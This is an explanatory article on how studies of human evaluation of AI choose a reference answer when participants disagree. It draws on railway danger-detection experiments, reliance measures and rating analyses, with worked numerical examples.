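# What counts as a correct AI decision when the people judging it disagree

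## How people judge an AI's decision and what "correct" can mean

Researchers who study how people evaluate artificial intelligence (AI) often show participants a decision by an AI system and ask whether it is correct. They then analyse the answers according to whether the AI was right. This works well when nobody doubts the right answer, as when an AI labels a photograph of a dog "cat". When participants disagree about the right answer, the researchers have to choose whose answer counts, and that choice can change the results.

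An AI might label a picture of a person walking on a railway track "not dangerous". Many people would call that a serious mistake, but someone who assumes that the person has seen the train and will leave the track in time can accept the label. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (XAI means explainable AI), expected participants in a railway experiment to differ in this way and planned the analysis accordingly.

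People also depart from official answers in areas other than railways. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) examined nine AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, each with a single answer labeled "correct". On average, people gave that answer in 69.7% of trials. Carelessness and faulty labels probably explain some of the other responses. But some benchmark questions, such as whether an act is morally permissible, may have no single right answer.

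### Reference answers, accuracy and ratings

A study's *reference answer* is the answer it treats as correct when scoring an AI or a participant. Machine-learning researchers usually call it the "ground truth". *Position* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) recounts that remote sensing has used the term since the 1960s, where it can mean a direct measurement at ground level rather than an interpretation of data from a distance. Reference answers now also come from experts, computer simulations and the votes of paid crowds.

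Högberg and colleagues argue that people construct each of these through a series of choices. One example is a widely used dataset that sorts mushrooms into "edible" and "poisonous". Its makers put mushrooms of unknown edibility into the poisonous class, and the dataset does not record which ones. A program that calls one of those mushrooms edible is therefore counted as wrong, even though nobody knew whether it was edible.

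*CogRail* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of railway images that also has reference answers of this kind. Experts sorted people and objects into three threat levels. Pedestrians lingering on the gravel beside the track are an example of a "potential threat", and an obstacle on the track is an example of a "serious threat". A person walking on the track would presumably count as a serious threat, regardless of what that person had noticed.

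*True accuracy* is whether the AI's decision matches the reference answer. Despite its name, it is a poor measure of accuracy when the reference answer is poor. *Perceived accuracy*, or *agreement*, is whether a participant says that the AI's decision is correct. In the railway case, participants would answer a yes-or-no question such as "Has the AI decided correctly?" A *performance rating* is a participant's score, usually from 0 to 100, for how well the AI did its job.

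Researchers often use a *simulated AI*, meaning that they write the decisions and explanations themselves and present them to participants as an AI's. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and found that seven simulated the AI. This method gives researchers full control over what the AI appears to decide, but it doesn't determine the reference answer. For example, a researcher can make the AI answer "not dangerous" for the person on the track, but whether that is an error depends on which answer is taken to be right.

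### Is the scene dangerous, did the AI decide correctly, and how good is the AI?

These three questions are easy to run together, and a participant looking at one picture may well answer all of them at once.

Whether the scene is dangerous depends only on the person, the track and the train, but whether the AI decided correctly also depends on its task. If the task is to classify scenes as dangerous or not, anyone who thinks the scene is dangerous must think that "not dangerous" is wrong. But an AI whose task is only to find people in the picture decides correctly when it highlights the walker, whether or not the scene is dangerous.

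People asked to judge an AI do not always keep to the assigned task. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, ran three simulated safety audits in which participants rated an AI that highlighted people near railway tracks. An instruction video explained that the AI's only job was to detect people and that it could not assess risk. In the first experiment, 33 participants watched sequences of ten images and rated the AI from 0 to 100. The average rating was 95.0 when the AI found everyone.

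When the AI missed people who were relatively hard to see, its ratings varied with where they stood. Müller sorted these misses by whether the person was inside the *train's profile*, the space where a passing train would hit them. The average rating was 36.3 if the person was inside the profile and less than 40 metres away, but 81.9 if the person was outside it and more than 80 metres away. The AI made the same detection error in both cases. Distance explains part of the gap, because nearer people may also seem easier to find, but not all of it. Among missed people less than 40 metres away, the average was 36.3 inside the profile and 68.6 outside. The other two experiments gave a similar pattern. Participants seem to have rated the AI partly on whether it would prevent a collision, although it hadn't been given that task.

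People judge an AI's performance by degree, and they consider more than its decision. They can accept a decision and still dislike the reasons for it. In *When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026), 59 participants first marked a simulated AI's decision as correct or incorrect. On the next screen, they saw the *concept images*, a set of similar pictures meant to explain what the AI had detected in the picture it classified, and rated the AI's performance. The average rating was 60.1 when all the concept images matched the original in the person's distance from the track, and 48.5 when only some of them did. Participants had already seen the decision in both conditions, so the explanation must have changed the rating.

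Whether an AI got a decision right can depend on whether people judge its ranking of risks, its label or its advice. Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, tested models that take both pictures and text, using a photograph taken from on the track and a request for camera settings to photograph moving trains. When instructed to judge safety, one small model, LFM2.5-VL-3B, gave "unsafe" a probability of 70.4% and so correctly labelled the scene unsafe. When given the request without the safety instruction, it explained shutter speeds and didn't warn about the track. Another model, Qwen3.5-2B, gave "unsafe" a probability of 26.9% for the photograph on the track and 8.5% for a rail yard seen from above. It ranked the two scenes correctly by risk but labelled both "safe".

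### Agreement set against accuracy

Given a reference answer, each participant's judgement falls into one of four categories, depending on whether the AI is right and whether the participant agrees with it.

| | Participant agrees with the AI | Participant disagrees with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | *Correct acceptance*: the participant recognises a sound decision | *False alarm*: the participant rejects a sound decision |
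| **AI is wrong** | *Miss*: the participant lets an error through | *Hit*: the participant catches an error |

Suppose the reference answer for the walker on the track is "dangerous". The AI's answer of "not dangerous" then belongs in the bottom row. A participant who rejects it scores a hit, and one who accepts it, trusting the walker to step aside, scores a miss. If the AI had answered "dangerous" and both participants had kept the same view of the scene, they would land in the top row, the first with a correct acceptance and the second with a false alarm.

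The names come from signal detection theory, the statistical study of how well people tell a signal from its absence. Here the signal is an error by the AI. (The AI can also have misses, as when it overlooks a person, but these are separate from the participant's.) In experiments where people make their own decisions with an AI's advice, the two kinds of mistake have other names. Raees and Papangelis define *over-reliance* as accepting wrong advice and *under-reliance* as rejecting right advice. They also point out that the plain rate of agreement (the total of the left-hand column), which eight of their 22 studies reported, does not show whether people agreed with the AI when it was right or when it was wrong.

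Both rows are necessary for judging how well somebody checks an AI. A test that scores only hits rewards suspicion, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* observes in its treatment of people who check AI output (*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026)). The standard remedy is a measure of sensitivity that sets the hit rate *H* against the false-alarm rate *FA*:

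*d′* = Φ⁻¹(*H*) − Φ⁻¹(*FA*)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. A participant who rejects nine out of ten wrong decisions and nine out of ten right ones has a high hit rate but can't tell right decisions from wrong ones. The two terms cancel, so *d′* is zero. If the same participant rejected only one out of ten right decisions, *d′* would be about 2.6.

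All of this assumes that the researcher knows which row a decision belongs in, which is doubtful in the case of the walker on the track. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) presents a framework for human oversight of AI that also treats monitoring as signal detection, in which success depends on whether the necessary cues are available to the monitor. A still picture may not show whether the walker has noticed the train. Participants then have to make their own assumption, and two equally attentive people can make different ones.

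### One decision, ten participants

Suppose ten participants see the person on the track and the AI's decision, "not dangerous". Eight reject the decision and each rate the AI's performance at 30, while the two who accept it each rate its performance at 80.

A researcher whose reference answer is "dangerous" records one wrong decision, with an average rating of (8 × 30 + 2 × 80) / 10 = 40. On this scoring, eight participants caught the error and two missed it. The two high ratings raise the average above what it would have been had everyone noticed the error.

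Sorting the same data by the participants' own answers shows that they rated a decision 30 when they saw it as wrong and 80 when they saw it as right. The 50-point gap shows how strongly ratings go with agreement. The single figure of 40 hides that relationship, and no participant gave a rating close to 40.

The average also depends on who takes part. If five of the ten had trusted the walker to leave in time, and everyone had used the scale the same way, the average would have risen from 40 to 55, even though the AI's decision and the ratings within each group would not have changed. However, the sorted figures of 30 and 80 no longer show whether the AI was right, because they would be the same if the scene had been harmless and the eight had been wrong.

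### Three views of the correct answer, and why auditors need one

Researchers can take three views of such a case. The first is that the facts of the scene or a rule determine the correct answer, regardless of what participants think, and anyone who answers differently is mistaken. The second is that the decision should be judged against each participant's own answer, so it counts as wrong for the eight and right for the two. The third is that several answers can be correct, because the picture and the instructions allow more than one reasonable reading. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this by letting people mark every answer they find reasonable, so a person can choose "yes", "no" or both.

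The choice has practical consequences for safety audits. Germany's Federal Railway Authority has funded a project for 2024 to 2026 on how explainable AI could improve the safety evaluation of railway AI systems (TU Dresden, 2023). One of its questions is how human assessors can be sure that their assessment is reliable enough. If the ten participants were auditors, the three views would suggest different responses to the two who accepted "not dangerous". If the correct answer is fixed, these two auditors let a dangerous error through and may need training or a second check. If each auditor's own answer counts as correct, their ratings show how people treat an AI they believe is right, which is useful to know but can't certify that the AI is safe. If both answers are reasonable, the audit question may be at fault, because it should have specified whether to assume that the walker has seen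 the train.

An audit can also go wrong if the auditors answer a different question from the one they were asked, even when that question is clear. Müller draws this warning from the person-detection experiments, in which raters applied their own standards to a system with a narrower task. Auditors who did the same would be lenient with a detector that often missed people far from the train, even if another part of the system needed those detections to work out who was about to step onto the track.

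Readers of an audit can allow for such things only if they know what counted as correct. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) therefore asks evaluators to report how they defined correctness and how they validated the ground truth, including any ambiguity in the items and how much raters agreed. For the person on the track, evaluators would publish the eight-to-two split along with the reference answer.

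## The view that the correct answer is fixed independently of participants

The main argument for fixing the correct answer independently of the participants is that they could all be wrong, even if they agreed. When ten people split eight to two about the walker on the track, the split shows that they disagree, but not who is mistaken. If their own answers set the standard, none of them could be mistaken, and researchers couldn't find any errors.

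People make mistakes that can't be detected from their answers alone. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, showed 400 participants photographs of glass jars and asked how many chickpeas or jellybeans each jar held. The researchers had hand-counted 403 chickpeas in one jar and 856 jellybeans in the other. Before seeing any advice, participants guessed about 20% too low on average, so pooling their guesses would not have produced the right number. Their confidence was not a reliable guide either, because in some conditions it rose more after they wrongly followed or wrongly rejected an AI's advice than after they handled it correctly.

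Agreement among people can also mislead. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) cites Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which participants answered an easy visual question after everyone around them had given the same wrong answer. On average, participants went along with the group in 37% of trials. If participants' answers were the standard, these wrong answers would count as correct.

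### Where a fixed answer can come from

Sometimes researchers know the correct answer because they know where the materials came from. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked participants to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The reviews came from a collection of 400 genuine reviews and 400 that crowd workers had invented. Without help, participants classified about 55% of the reviews correctly, when guessing would have given 50%. The correct answer was still definite, because it depended on how each review was produced and not on how well participants could identify it.

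A rule can also fix the answer. A researcher can apply the train's profile using only the person's position and the outline of the space that a passing train occupies, so anyone with the same measurements will get the same result. Müller combined this rule with three bands of distance from the train: under 40 metres, 40 to 80 metres, and over 80 metres.

For predictions, researchers can use a record of what happened as the correct answer. Tsuchiya and Baba asked 348 participants to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again. Wanting to meet someone again is a matter of taste, but a participant can still be wrong about what another person will choose. A drawback of using recorded outcomes is that a sensible prediction may turn out wrong through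 bad luck.

(Specialists can supply reference answers too, as with the official answer keys that Bo and colleagues used for questions from a law school admission test, but relying on specialists raises questions of its own.)

Two of these standards can give opposite answers for the same picture. *RailGoerl24* (Tagiew, Wunderlich and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset for developing systems that detect people in front of trains. The researchers filmed amateur actors, some of them lying on the tracks, from a locomotive at a railway test centre in Görlitz, Germany. For safety, the train always moved away from the actors. These scenes were harmless if judged by what happened, but an actor lying across the rails is in the danger zone if judged by the train's profile. A researcher who wants a fixed answer about danger therefore has to choose the standard first.

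It is much easier to settle whether a person is present. The dataset contains 61 video sequences, with 12,205 frames and 33,556 rectangles that mark people. An algorithm drew the rectangles, and human reviewers checked and corrected them. Their judgement affects the labels but not whether the actors were there, and anyone who doubts a rectangle can compare it with the frame.

### The two-stage design: own answer, AI advice, final answer

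Once the correct answer is fixed, researchers can measure whether an AI's advice helps or harms people's decisions. Participants usually answer on their own first, then see the AI's advice and give a final answer. Raees and Papangelis found this kind of sequence in 20 of their 22 studies.

The answer a person gives before seeing the AI's advice matters because someone who ends up agreeing with the AI may have held that view all along. Suppose a doctor and an AI both miss a cancer. If the doctor had missed it from the start, the advice only confirmed the mistake, but if the doctor had spotted the cancer and then dropped the diagnosis, the advice caused the mistake. A study that records only the final answer can't distinguish these cases.

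Schemmer and colleagues therefore leave out trials in which the first answer already matched the advice. In a yes-or-no task, every remaining trial has one party in the right, either the participant or the AI. *Over-reliance* then means giving up a correct answer to follow wrong advice, and *under-reliance* means keeping a wrong answer despite correct advice. Both definitions are narrower than the common ones, which ignore the first answer. The corresponding measures of success are:

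*Relative AI reliance* = switches to correct advice ÷ all trials with a wrong first answer and correct advice

*Relative self-reliance* = own correct answers kept ÷ all trials with a correct first answer and wrong advice

Suppose that a group of participants makes 100 yes-or-no decisions, with these results:

| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer right | Final answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
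| Wrong | Right | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Right | Wrong | 18 | 7 | 25 |
| Right | Right | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 15 | 15 |

The next table gives the measures for these counts and two measures that ignore correctness, as defined in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023). The *agreement fraction* is the share of all final answers that match the AI's. The *switch fraction* is the share of initial disagreements in which the participant moved to the AI's answer. The last column gives the results if every reference answer were reversed, so that each "yes" became a "no".

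| Measure | Calculation | Result | With reference answers reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 8 / 20 | 40% | 28% |
| Under-reliance | 12 / 20 | 60% | 72% |
| Relative self-reliance | 18 / 25 | 72% | 60% |
| Over-reliance | 7 / 25 | 28% | 40% |
| Switch fraction | (8 + 7) / 45 | 33% | 33% |
| Agreement fraction | (8 + 7 + 40 + 15) / 100 | 70% | 70% |

If the reference answers were reversed, every success would count as a failure. The eight people who rightly changed their minds would count as misled by the AI, so the 40% for relative AI reliance would become the figure for over-reliance. The switch and agreement fractions would stay the same, because they measure only whether people followed the AI. Judging whether people were right to follow it requires a reference answer, and so does measuring false trust, the share of the AI answers a participant judged correct that are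 in fact incorrect.

The figures also depend on the denominator. The broader definition of over-reliance also includes the 15 participants who shared the AI's mistake from the start, which gives 22 out of 40, or 55%. A formula in Raees and Papangelis divides the seven harmful switches by all 45 disagreements, which gives 16%. The over-reliance rate for the same decisions can therefore be 55%, 28% or 16%.

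Even when the correct answer is fixed, wrong advice can improve a participant's answer. If a participant guesses that the jar holds 150 chickpeas and the AI suggests 300, moving towards the AI's number brings the participant closer to the correct count of 403. Bo and colleagues count that move as correct reliance. They treat the admission test differently because all four wrong options for each question are equally wrong.

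### Why researchers need both measures of success

People can correct more of their wrong answers simply by following the AI more often, but they then abandon more of their correct ones. When three AIs advised participants on the income task, Tsuchiya and Baba found that participants were more likely to follow unanimous advice, whether it was right or wrong. Participants whose first answer was wrong switched to correct advice 90% of the time when the AIs were unanimous, compared with 46% when they were split. Participants whose first answer was correct kept it only 21% of the time when all three AIs gave wrong advice, compared with 60% when two did.

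Explanations can have a similar effect. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), relative AI reliance was between 0.3% and 32.9% higher when explanations included examples than when they only pointed out important features. Relative self-reliance was between 1.0% and 24.6% lower with examples than with no explanation. These ranges are too wide to say how large either effect is, but reporting only the first effect would have made the examples look purely helpful.

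Schemmer and colleagues found more encouraging results with hotel reviews. When the AI highlighted the words behind its decision, relative AI reliance rose from 29.6% to 38.9%, while relative self-reliance hardly changed (71.9% without highlighting and 69.5% with it). Participants seem to have become more willing to accept good advice without becoming much more likely to accept bad advice, although the rise in AI reliance was only just statistically significant (p = 0.05).

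People can rely on an AI correctly more often without getting better at telling good advice from bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the AI presented its advice. With one form of advice, participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not significant. The effect of explanations on how often participants followed the AI did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice.

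*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) rejects the acceptance rate as a measure of reliance for a related reason. It reanalyses an earlier hotel-review experiment in which researchers measured trust by how often participants accepted the AI's recommendations. It instead uses the payoff from participants' decisions, and calculating that payoff again requires knowing which reviews were fake.

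### Müller's person-detection experiments

Müller asked for performance ratings rather than decisions, so these experiments had no two-stage design, but they still depended on a fixed answer. Participants saw each original picture beside a copy in which red ellipses covered the people the AI had supposedly detected. Müller had placed the ellipses by hand and so knew exactly which people the AI had missed.

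Each participant in Experiment 1 rated 48 ten-image sequences, most of them from RailGoerl24. In a third of the sequences, the AI detected everyone. In another third, it made "plausible" misses, overlooking people who were relatively hard to see because they were small, partly hidden or in an unusual posture. In the rest, it made "implausible" misses, overlooking people in plain sight. The sequences came in groups of three similar scenes, such as three different people lying on the tracks. Müller rotated the three levels of AI performance across these scenes from one participant to the next, so that differences between the scenes would not distort the comparison.

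Participants rated the AI on each image, watched the sequence again, rated the AI on the whole sequence and explained that rating in writing. The average rating for whole sequences was 95.0 when the AI detected everyone, 66.2 for plausible misses and 53.9 for implausible ones. Missing anyone at all lowered the average rating by almost 29 points, and missing someone obvious lowered it by only about 12 more.

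Experiments 2 and 3 each had 33 new participants and kept the perfect detections and the plausible misses. Experiment 2 replaced the implausible misses with false alarms, in which the AI detected everyone but also highlighted an object such as a safety vest or a poster. Experiment 3 replaced them with sequences that contained both a plausible miss and a false alarm.

| | Everyone detected | Plausible misses | Third condition | Plausible miss: under 40 m, inside profile | Plausible miss: over 80 m, outside profile |
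|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 95.0 | 66.2 | 53.9 (implausible misses) | 36.3 | 81.9 |
| Experiment 2 | 95.1 | 65.3 | 78.8 (false alarms) | 38.3 | 80.1 |
| Experiment 3 | 95.8 | 71.5 | 65.1 (miss and false alarm) | 44.8 | 84.9 |

The results for plausible misses were similar each time, even though the AI's other mistakes changed. False alarms lowered the AI's average less than misses did. A false alarm alone lowered it by 16.3 points in Experiment 2, but adding one to a miss lowered it by only 6.4 points in Experiment 3.

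The position of the missed person made the largest difference. In Experiment 1, plausible misses averaged lower inside the train's profile than outside it, both under 40 metres and further away. The averages were 56.9 inside and 76.5 outside from 40 to 80 metres, and 62.3 and 81.9 beyond that. Implausible misses, where everyone was in plain sight, showed a similar gap, averaging about 45 inside the profile and about 65 outside it, with no significant effect of distance.

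In Experiment 2, Müller compared false alarms with misses outside the train's profile. Participants rated the misses lower than the false alarms when the person or object was less than 40 metres away (68.5 against 77.8), but there was no significant difference at greater distances. They seem to have minded a miss more when it might lead to a collision.

The evidence on position is limited because Müller compared different scenes instead of moving the same person in and out of the profile, and the scenes may differ in other ways. For example, large groups often appeared in dangerous places such as on the tracks. This could explain why plausible misses in Experiment 1 averaged 75.9 with five to seven people in the picture but only 58.7 with eight or more.

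Participants' written explanations nevertheless support the same interpretation. In Experiment 1, 15.2% mentioned the person's distance from the train and 13.7% mentioned whether the person was on the tracks. Only 0.9% mentioned what the person might do next, which is what someone who trusts the person to step aside would be thinking about. These participants were students and other laypeople, whereas train drivers judge danger from more cues, including body language and what a person seems to have noticed.

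### What the known answer revealed

The AI's only task was to detect people, so a missed person counted as a miss wherever they stood. Because the size of the AI's error was known, the 45.6-point gap in ratings between the extreme positions in Experiment 1 could not be explained only by the AI doing worse in some scenes. Participants were rating more than how well the AI did its assigned task. If their ratings had been the only measure of its performance, a detector that missed people on the track would have looked much less accurate than one that missed the same number of people beside the track.

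It was reasonable for participants to care about the consequences when asked "How well has the AI done its job?", because a miss on the track can kill someone. Müller suggests that developers might want future AI systems to combine detection with a sense of danger, as people do.

Knowing whom the AI missed also doesn't determine what rating it deserves. In Experiment 1, sequences in which the AI missed someone in two of the ten images averaged 68.9, compared with 55.5 when the misses affected three images and 57.8 when they affected all ten, so participants were clearly not counting images. Participants also rated whole sequences lower than the average of their own ratings for the ten images, by 8.3 points for plausible misses and 15.1 for implausible ones. The gap was 10.8 points for misses in Experiment 2 and 7.2 in Experiment 3, and it disappeared when the AI detected everyone. Apparently,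 a few images with misses lowered the rating of the whole sequence by more than their share. The reference answer shows how many images contained a mistake, but someone still has to decide how serious an occasional miss is.

### Presence can be checked, but can danger?

A critic can accept all of this and object that these examples are too easy. A person is either in the picture or not, and the jar holds 403 chickpeas whatever anyone thinks. Whether the walker is in danger may not be as fixed, because it seems to depend on whether they have noticed the train and what they will do next. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) raises a similar problem for personal and moral advice, where there may be no single objectively correct answer. If there is none, nobody can calculate how often people switch to the correct advice. Raees and Papangelis also note that researchers have mostly studied these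 measures in tasks with fixed answers, where people either accept or reject the advice.

Defenders of a fixed answer can reply that a rule can also determine what counts as dangerous. An audit could classify a scene as dangerous whenever someone is inside the train's profile and less than 80 metres away. The walker would then be in danger whether or not they had seen the train, and the two participants who accepted "not dangerous" would have missed an error. The rule can deliberately leave out the walker's intentions, since a wrong guess about them could be fatal. Auditors could apply such a rule consistently, though it may not capture what danger is.

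A mismatch counts as a participant's mistake, however, only if the participant knows the rule. Müller's participants knew that the AI's task was to detect people, so they departed from their instructions when they considered position. If researchers apply the 80-metre rule without telling participants, someone whose answer conflicts with it may have a different idea of danger.

The choice of limit also affects the reliance measures. Suppose a participant first calls a scene with someone on the track 60 metres away "dangerous", then switches to "not dangerous" on the AI's advice. The switch counts as over-reliance if the limit is 80 metres, but as a success if the limit is 40 metres.

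## The view that each participant's own answer should be used

A rule cannot influence the ratings of participants who have never heard of it. Suppose a participant accepts "not dangerous" as the answer for the walker on the track and rates the AI highly. A rule about the train's profile may show that the AI was wrong, but the participant probably rated it highly because they thought it was right. Researchers who want to explain ratings therefore have good reason to sort the AI's decisions by each participant's own answer.

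This argument assumes that the scene determines what the picture shows, the picture shapes what a participant believes, and the belief affects the rating. If the scene and picture affect the rating only through that belief, the reference answer should not help predict the rating once researchers know whether the participant agreed with the AI. People who accept a wrong decision should then rate the AI as highly as people who accept a right one. That may not be exactly true, because people who accept a wrong decision may be less confident and give a lower rating. Researchers could check by choosing a reference answer and testing whether it still predicts ratings among participants who gave the same yes-or-no answer.

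### Ratings can differ when accuracy does not

*How Accurate Does It Feel?* (Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues, 2023) kept accuracy constant and still found different ratings. Participants read sentences by people describing a laptop or a jacket they wanted to buy. Each sentence was labelled "laptop" or "jacket", and participants said whether the label was correct. The researchers knew the right answers because they knew which product each writer had in mind.

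The labels came from fictional classifiers, each with its own group of 45 participants. Three of the classifiers each mislabelled eight of the 30 sentences, for a true accuracy of 73%. They differed only in which sentences they got wrong. One made its mistakes on easy sentences, which everyone in an earlier test had classified correctly. Another made them on difficult sentences, which about 70–80% had classified correctly. The third made them on sentences such as "I am going to buy a new cheap one", where people did little better than guess.

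| Where the classifier made its mistakes | True accuracy | Agreement | Average rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy sentences | 73% | 64% | 5.29 |
| Difficult sentences | 73% | 79% | 5.49 |
| Sentences that were nearly impossible to classify | 73% | 86% | 5.87 |

Ratings rose with agreement. All three classifiers had the same true accuracy, so accuracy can't explain the rise. The gap between 5.29 and 5.49 was not significant, but 5.87 was significantly higher than both. The researchers did not tell participants who or what had produced the labels, and participants might have given different ratings if told the labels came from an AI.

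People's beliefs about accuracy can also change over time when accuracy does not. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) had 107 participants check a simulated face detector over three rounds of 30 images. The detector was right 80% of the time in every round, but participants' estimates of its accuracy fell between the first round and the third. Other participants checked a program that sorted textbook passages by subject, and their estimates rose over the rounds, although its accuracy also stayed the same. Explaining these changes requires looking at what participants believed.

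### A choice of analysis, not a theory of truth

A researcher can sort decisions by participants' answers without claiming that truth is subjective. To explain why jurors voted to convict, a researcher would want to know whether each juror believed the defendant was guilty, and this wouldn't make guilt a matter of opinion. Likewise, a researcher can record that a participant thought the AI was right even if the researcher believes the participant was badly mistaken.

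Müller takes this position in the concept-image study. As an example of an AI error in a safety-critical field, Müller describes an AI that classifies a person walking on the tracks as not dangerous, then points out that some participants might accept this decision even though it is an error.

Other researchers go further and use people's own answers to score the AI. Papenmeier and colleagues describe a method by Mitchell Gordon and colleagues that treats each person's stable opinion as the ground truth for that person. An AI could then be 90% accurate for one person and 60% for another. Müller did not need this step because the aim was to explain ratings rather than measure the AI's accuracy.

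### How the concept-image study worked

Müller wanted to know whether people give an AI credit for generalising. An AI that had grasped why the tracks are dangerous might respond in the same way to anyone on them, so its concept images would show people walking, standing and kneeling there. An evaluator could take this variety as a sign that the AI understood the danger or that it had not looked closely enough.

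The 33 participants were laypeople aged 20 to 68. Each completed 60 trials, one for each combination of six scenes, five kinds of concept images and two AI decisions. In three scenes, a person was walking towards the tracks, walking on them, or close to them and looking away. In the other three, a person was walking away from the tracks, standing on a platform, or sitting on a platform bench. Every trial used a different picture, so there were ten similar pictures of each scene.

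Müller simulated the AI and assembled each set of concept images, including the set for the person walking on the tracks, from five snippets of other railway pictures.

| Kind of concept images | What the five snippets showed |
|---|---|
| Precise | People walking on tracks |
| Generalised | People on tracks, some walking and some doing other things |
| Wrong action | People standing on tracks |
| Wrong relation | People walking, but in various positions relative to the tracks |
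| Irrelevant | People who wore similar clothes, such as blue jeans |

Each trial had three steps:

1. Participants saw the picture and the AI's decision, "dangerous" or "not dangerous". They answered the question "Has the AI decided correctly?" by pressing a button for a correct or an incorrect decision.
2. They saw the picture again, with coloured highlighting on the areas that the AI had supposedly used, beside the concept images. They answered the question "How well has the AI done its job?" on a scale from 0 to 100.
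3. They wrote a short label for what the AI had seen and explained their rating.

Participants had to judge the decision before they saw the concept images, so the images could not influence that judgement. If the decision and the images had appeared together, poor images might have persuaded some participants that the decision was wrong too. Agreement would then have depended partly on the explanation.

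The instructions also affect how to read the ratings. Participants watched a seven-minute video explaining that they could consider whether the decision was correct, how well the concept images matched the picture, and how well those images matched the decision. They could weigh these as they liked, so a low rating for a decision they rejected was a reasonable response to the task. In Müller's person-detection experiments, by contrast, participants went beyond the AI's assigned job.

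### Why Müller sorted the ratings by perceived accuracy

Müller needed to take accuracy into account because a serious error might outweigh the quality of the AI's concept images. If the AI calls a person on the tracks "not dangerous", participants may rate it very low however good the images are. An analysis that mixed right and wrong decisions could miss this.

Müller then had to decide whose view of accuracy to use, and chose the participants' own because they were likely to disagree about danger, with some trusting the walker to leave the track in time. (Even train drivers vary widely in which scenes they call dangerous, as Müller notes.)

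Müller presents this as an expectation, and the results do not include the share of participants who accepted "not dangerous" for a person on the tracks. However, two participants never disagreed with the AI in one condition, although the scenes ranged from people on the tracks to people sitting on a platform. These two may have had unusual views of danger or may have gone along with the AI.

### What the ratings showed

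The table gives the average ratings. The bottom row is the average of the five figures above it.

| Concept images | Agreed with "dangerous" | Agreed with "not dangerous" | Disagreed with "dangerous" | Disagreed with "not dangerous" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | 90.8 | 86.5 | 40.7 | 33.1 |
| Generalised | 78.5 | 76.3 | 38.5 | 25.7 |
| Wrong action | 81.3 | 74.7 | 37.4 | 33.1 |
| Wrong relation | 65.9 | 48.9 | 21.7 | 23.0 |
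| Irrelevant | 44.3 | 50.5 | 18.3 | 14.4 |
| *Average* | *72.2* | *67.4* | *31.3* | *25.9* |

The cells average about 70 when participants agreed with the AI and 29 when they disagreed. Müller reported tests only for effects that involved the concept images, so this 41-point gap has no published test. It is larger than the 31-point gap between precise and irrelevant images, the best and worst explanations, across all conditions.

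The average ratings under agreement and disagreement do not overlap. The lowest average under agreement was 44.3, for a "dangerous" decision with irrelevant images, and the highest under disagreement was 40.7, for a "dangerous" decision with precise images. On average, participants preferred an AI that made what they saw as the right decision for a bad reason to one that looked at the right things but made what they saw as the wrong decision.

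When participants thought the scene was dangerous and saw precise images, meaning concept images that closely matched the scene, the figure was 90.8 if the AI decided "dangerous" and 33.1 if it decided "not dangerous", a difference of 57.7 points. When participants thought the scene was *not* dangerous, the corresponding difference was 45.8 points (86.5 against 40.7). They seem to have penalised the AI more for overlooking a danger than for seeing one where there was none, although Müller did not report a test of this either.

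In their written explanations, participants mentioned the concept images in 87.7% of trials and the AI's decision in 74.4%. These counts alone would make the concept images seem more important than the decision, but people may not bother to write down something as obvious as the AI being wrong, especially when they have just pressed a button to say so.

### How agreement changed the effect of the concept images

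Across all conditions, participants rated the AI highest with precise images (62.8) and lowest with irrelevant ones (31.9). Generalised images averaged 54.8, about the same as images with wrong actions (56.6), and images with wrong relations averaged 39.9. These results contradicted Müller's predictions that participants would rate generalised images as highly as precise ones and higher than wrong actions. Participants cared much more about whether the images preserved the person's position relative to the tracks than whether they preserved the person's action. They mentioned this position in at least 87% of their labels for every kind of concept image except the irrelevant ones, but mentioned the action in only 35–56%.

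This overall pattern hides a large difference between agreement and disagreement. Averaged over the two AI decisions, the ratings for precise and irrelevant images were:

- 88.7 and 47.4 when participants agreed, a difference of 41.3 points
- 36.9 and 16.4 when participants disagreed, a difference of 20.5 points

Statisticians call this an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Here the choice of concept images made about twice as much difference when participants thought the AI was right. Müller found this interaction significant (p < 0.001).

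When participants agreed with the AI, they rated precise images significantly higher than generalised ones and wrong actions, but when they disagreed, their ratings of the three did not differ significantly. Wrong relations still lowered the rating, and irrelevant images lowered it further.

The results also depended on the AI's decision. When participants agreed with the AI that a scene was dangerous, wrong relations averaged 65.9, compared with 44.3 for irrelevant images. When they agreed that a scene was not dangerous, wrong relations did no better than irrelevant images (48.9 and 50.5), probably because some of the snippets suggested danger. If the AI calls a person on a platform safe but then shows people standing in various places, including near the tracks, its explanation seems to contradict its decision. When participants rejected "not dangerous", only the irrelevant images differed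 significantly from the rest.

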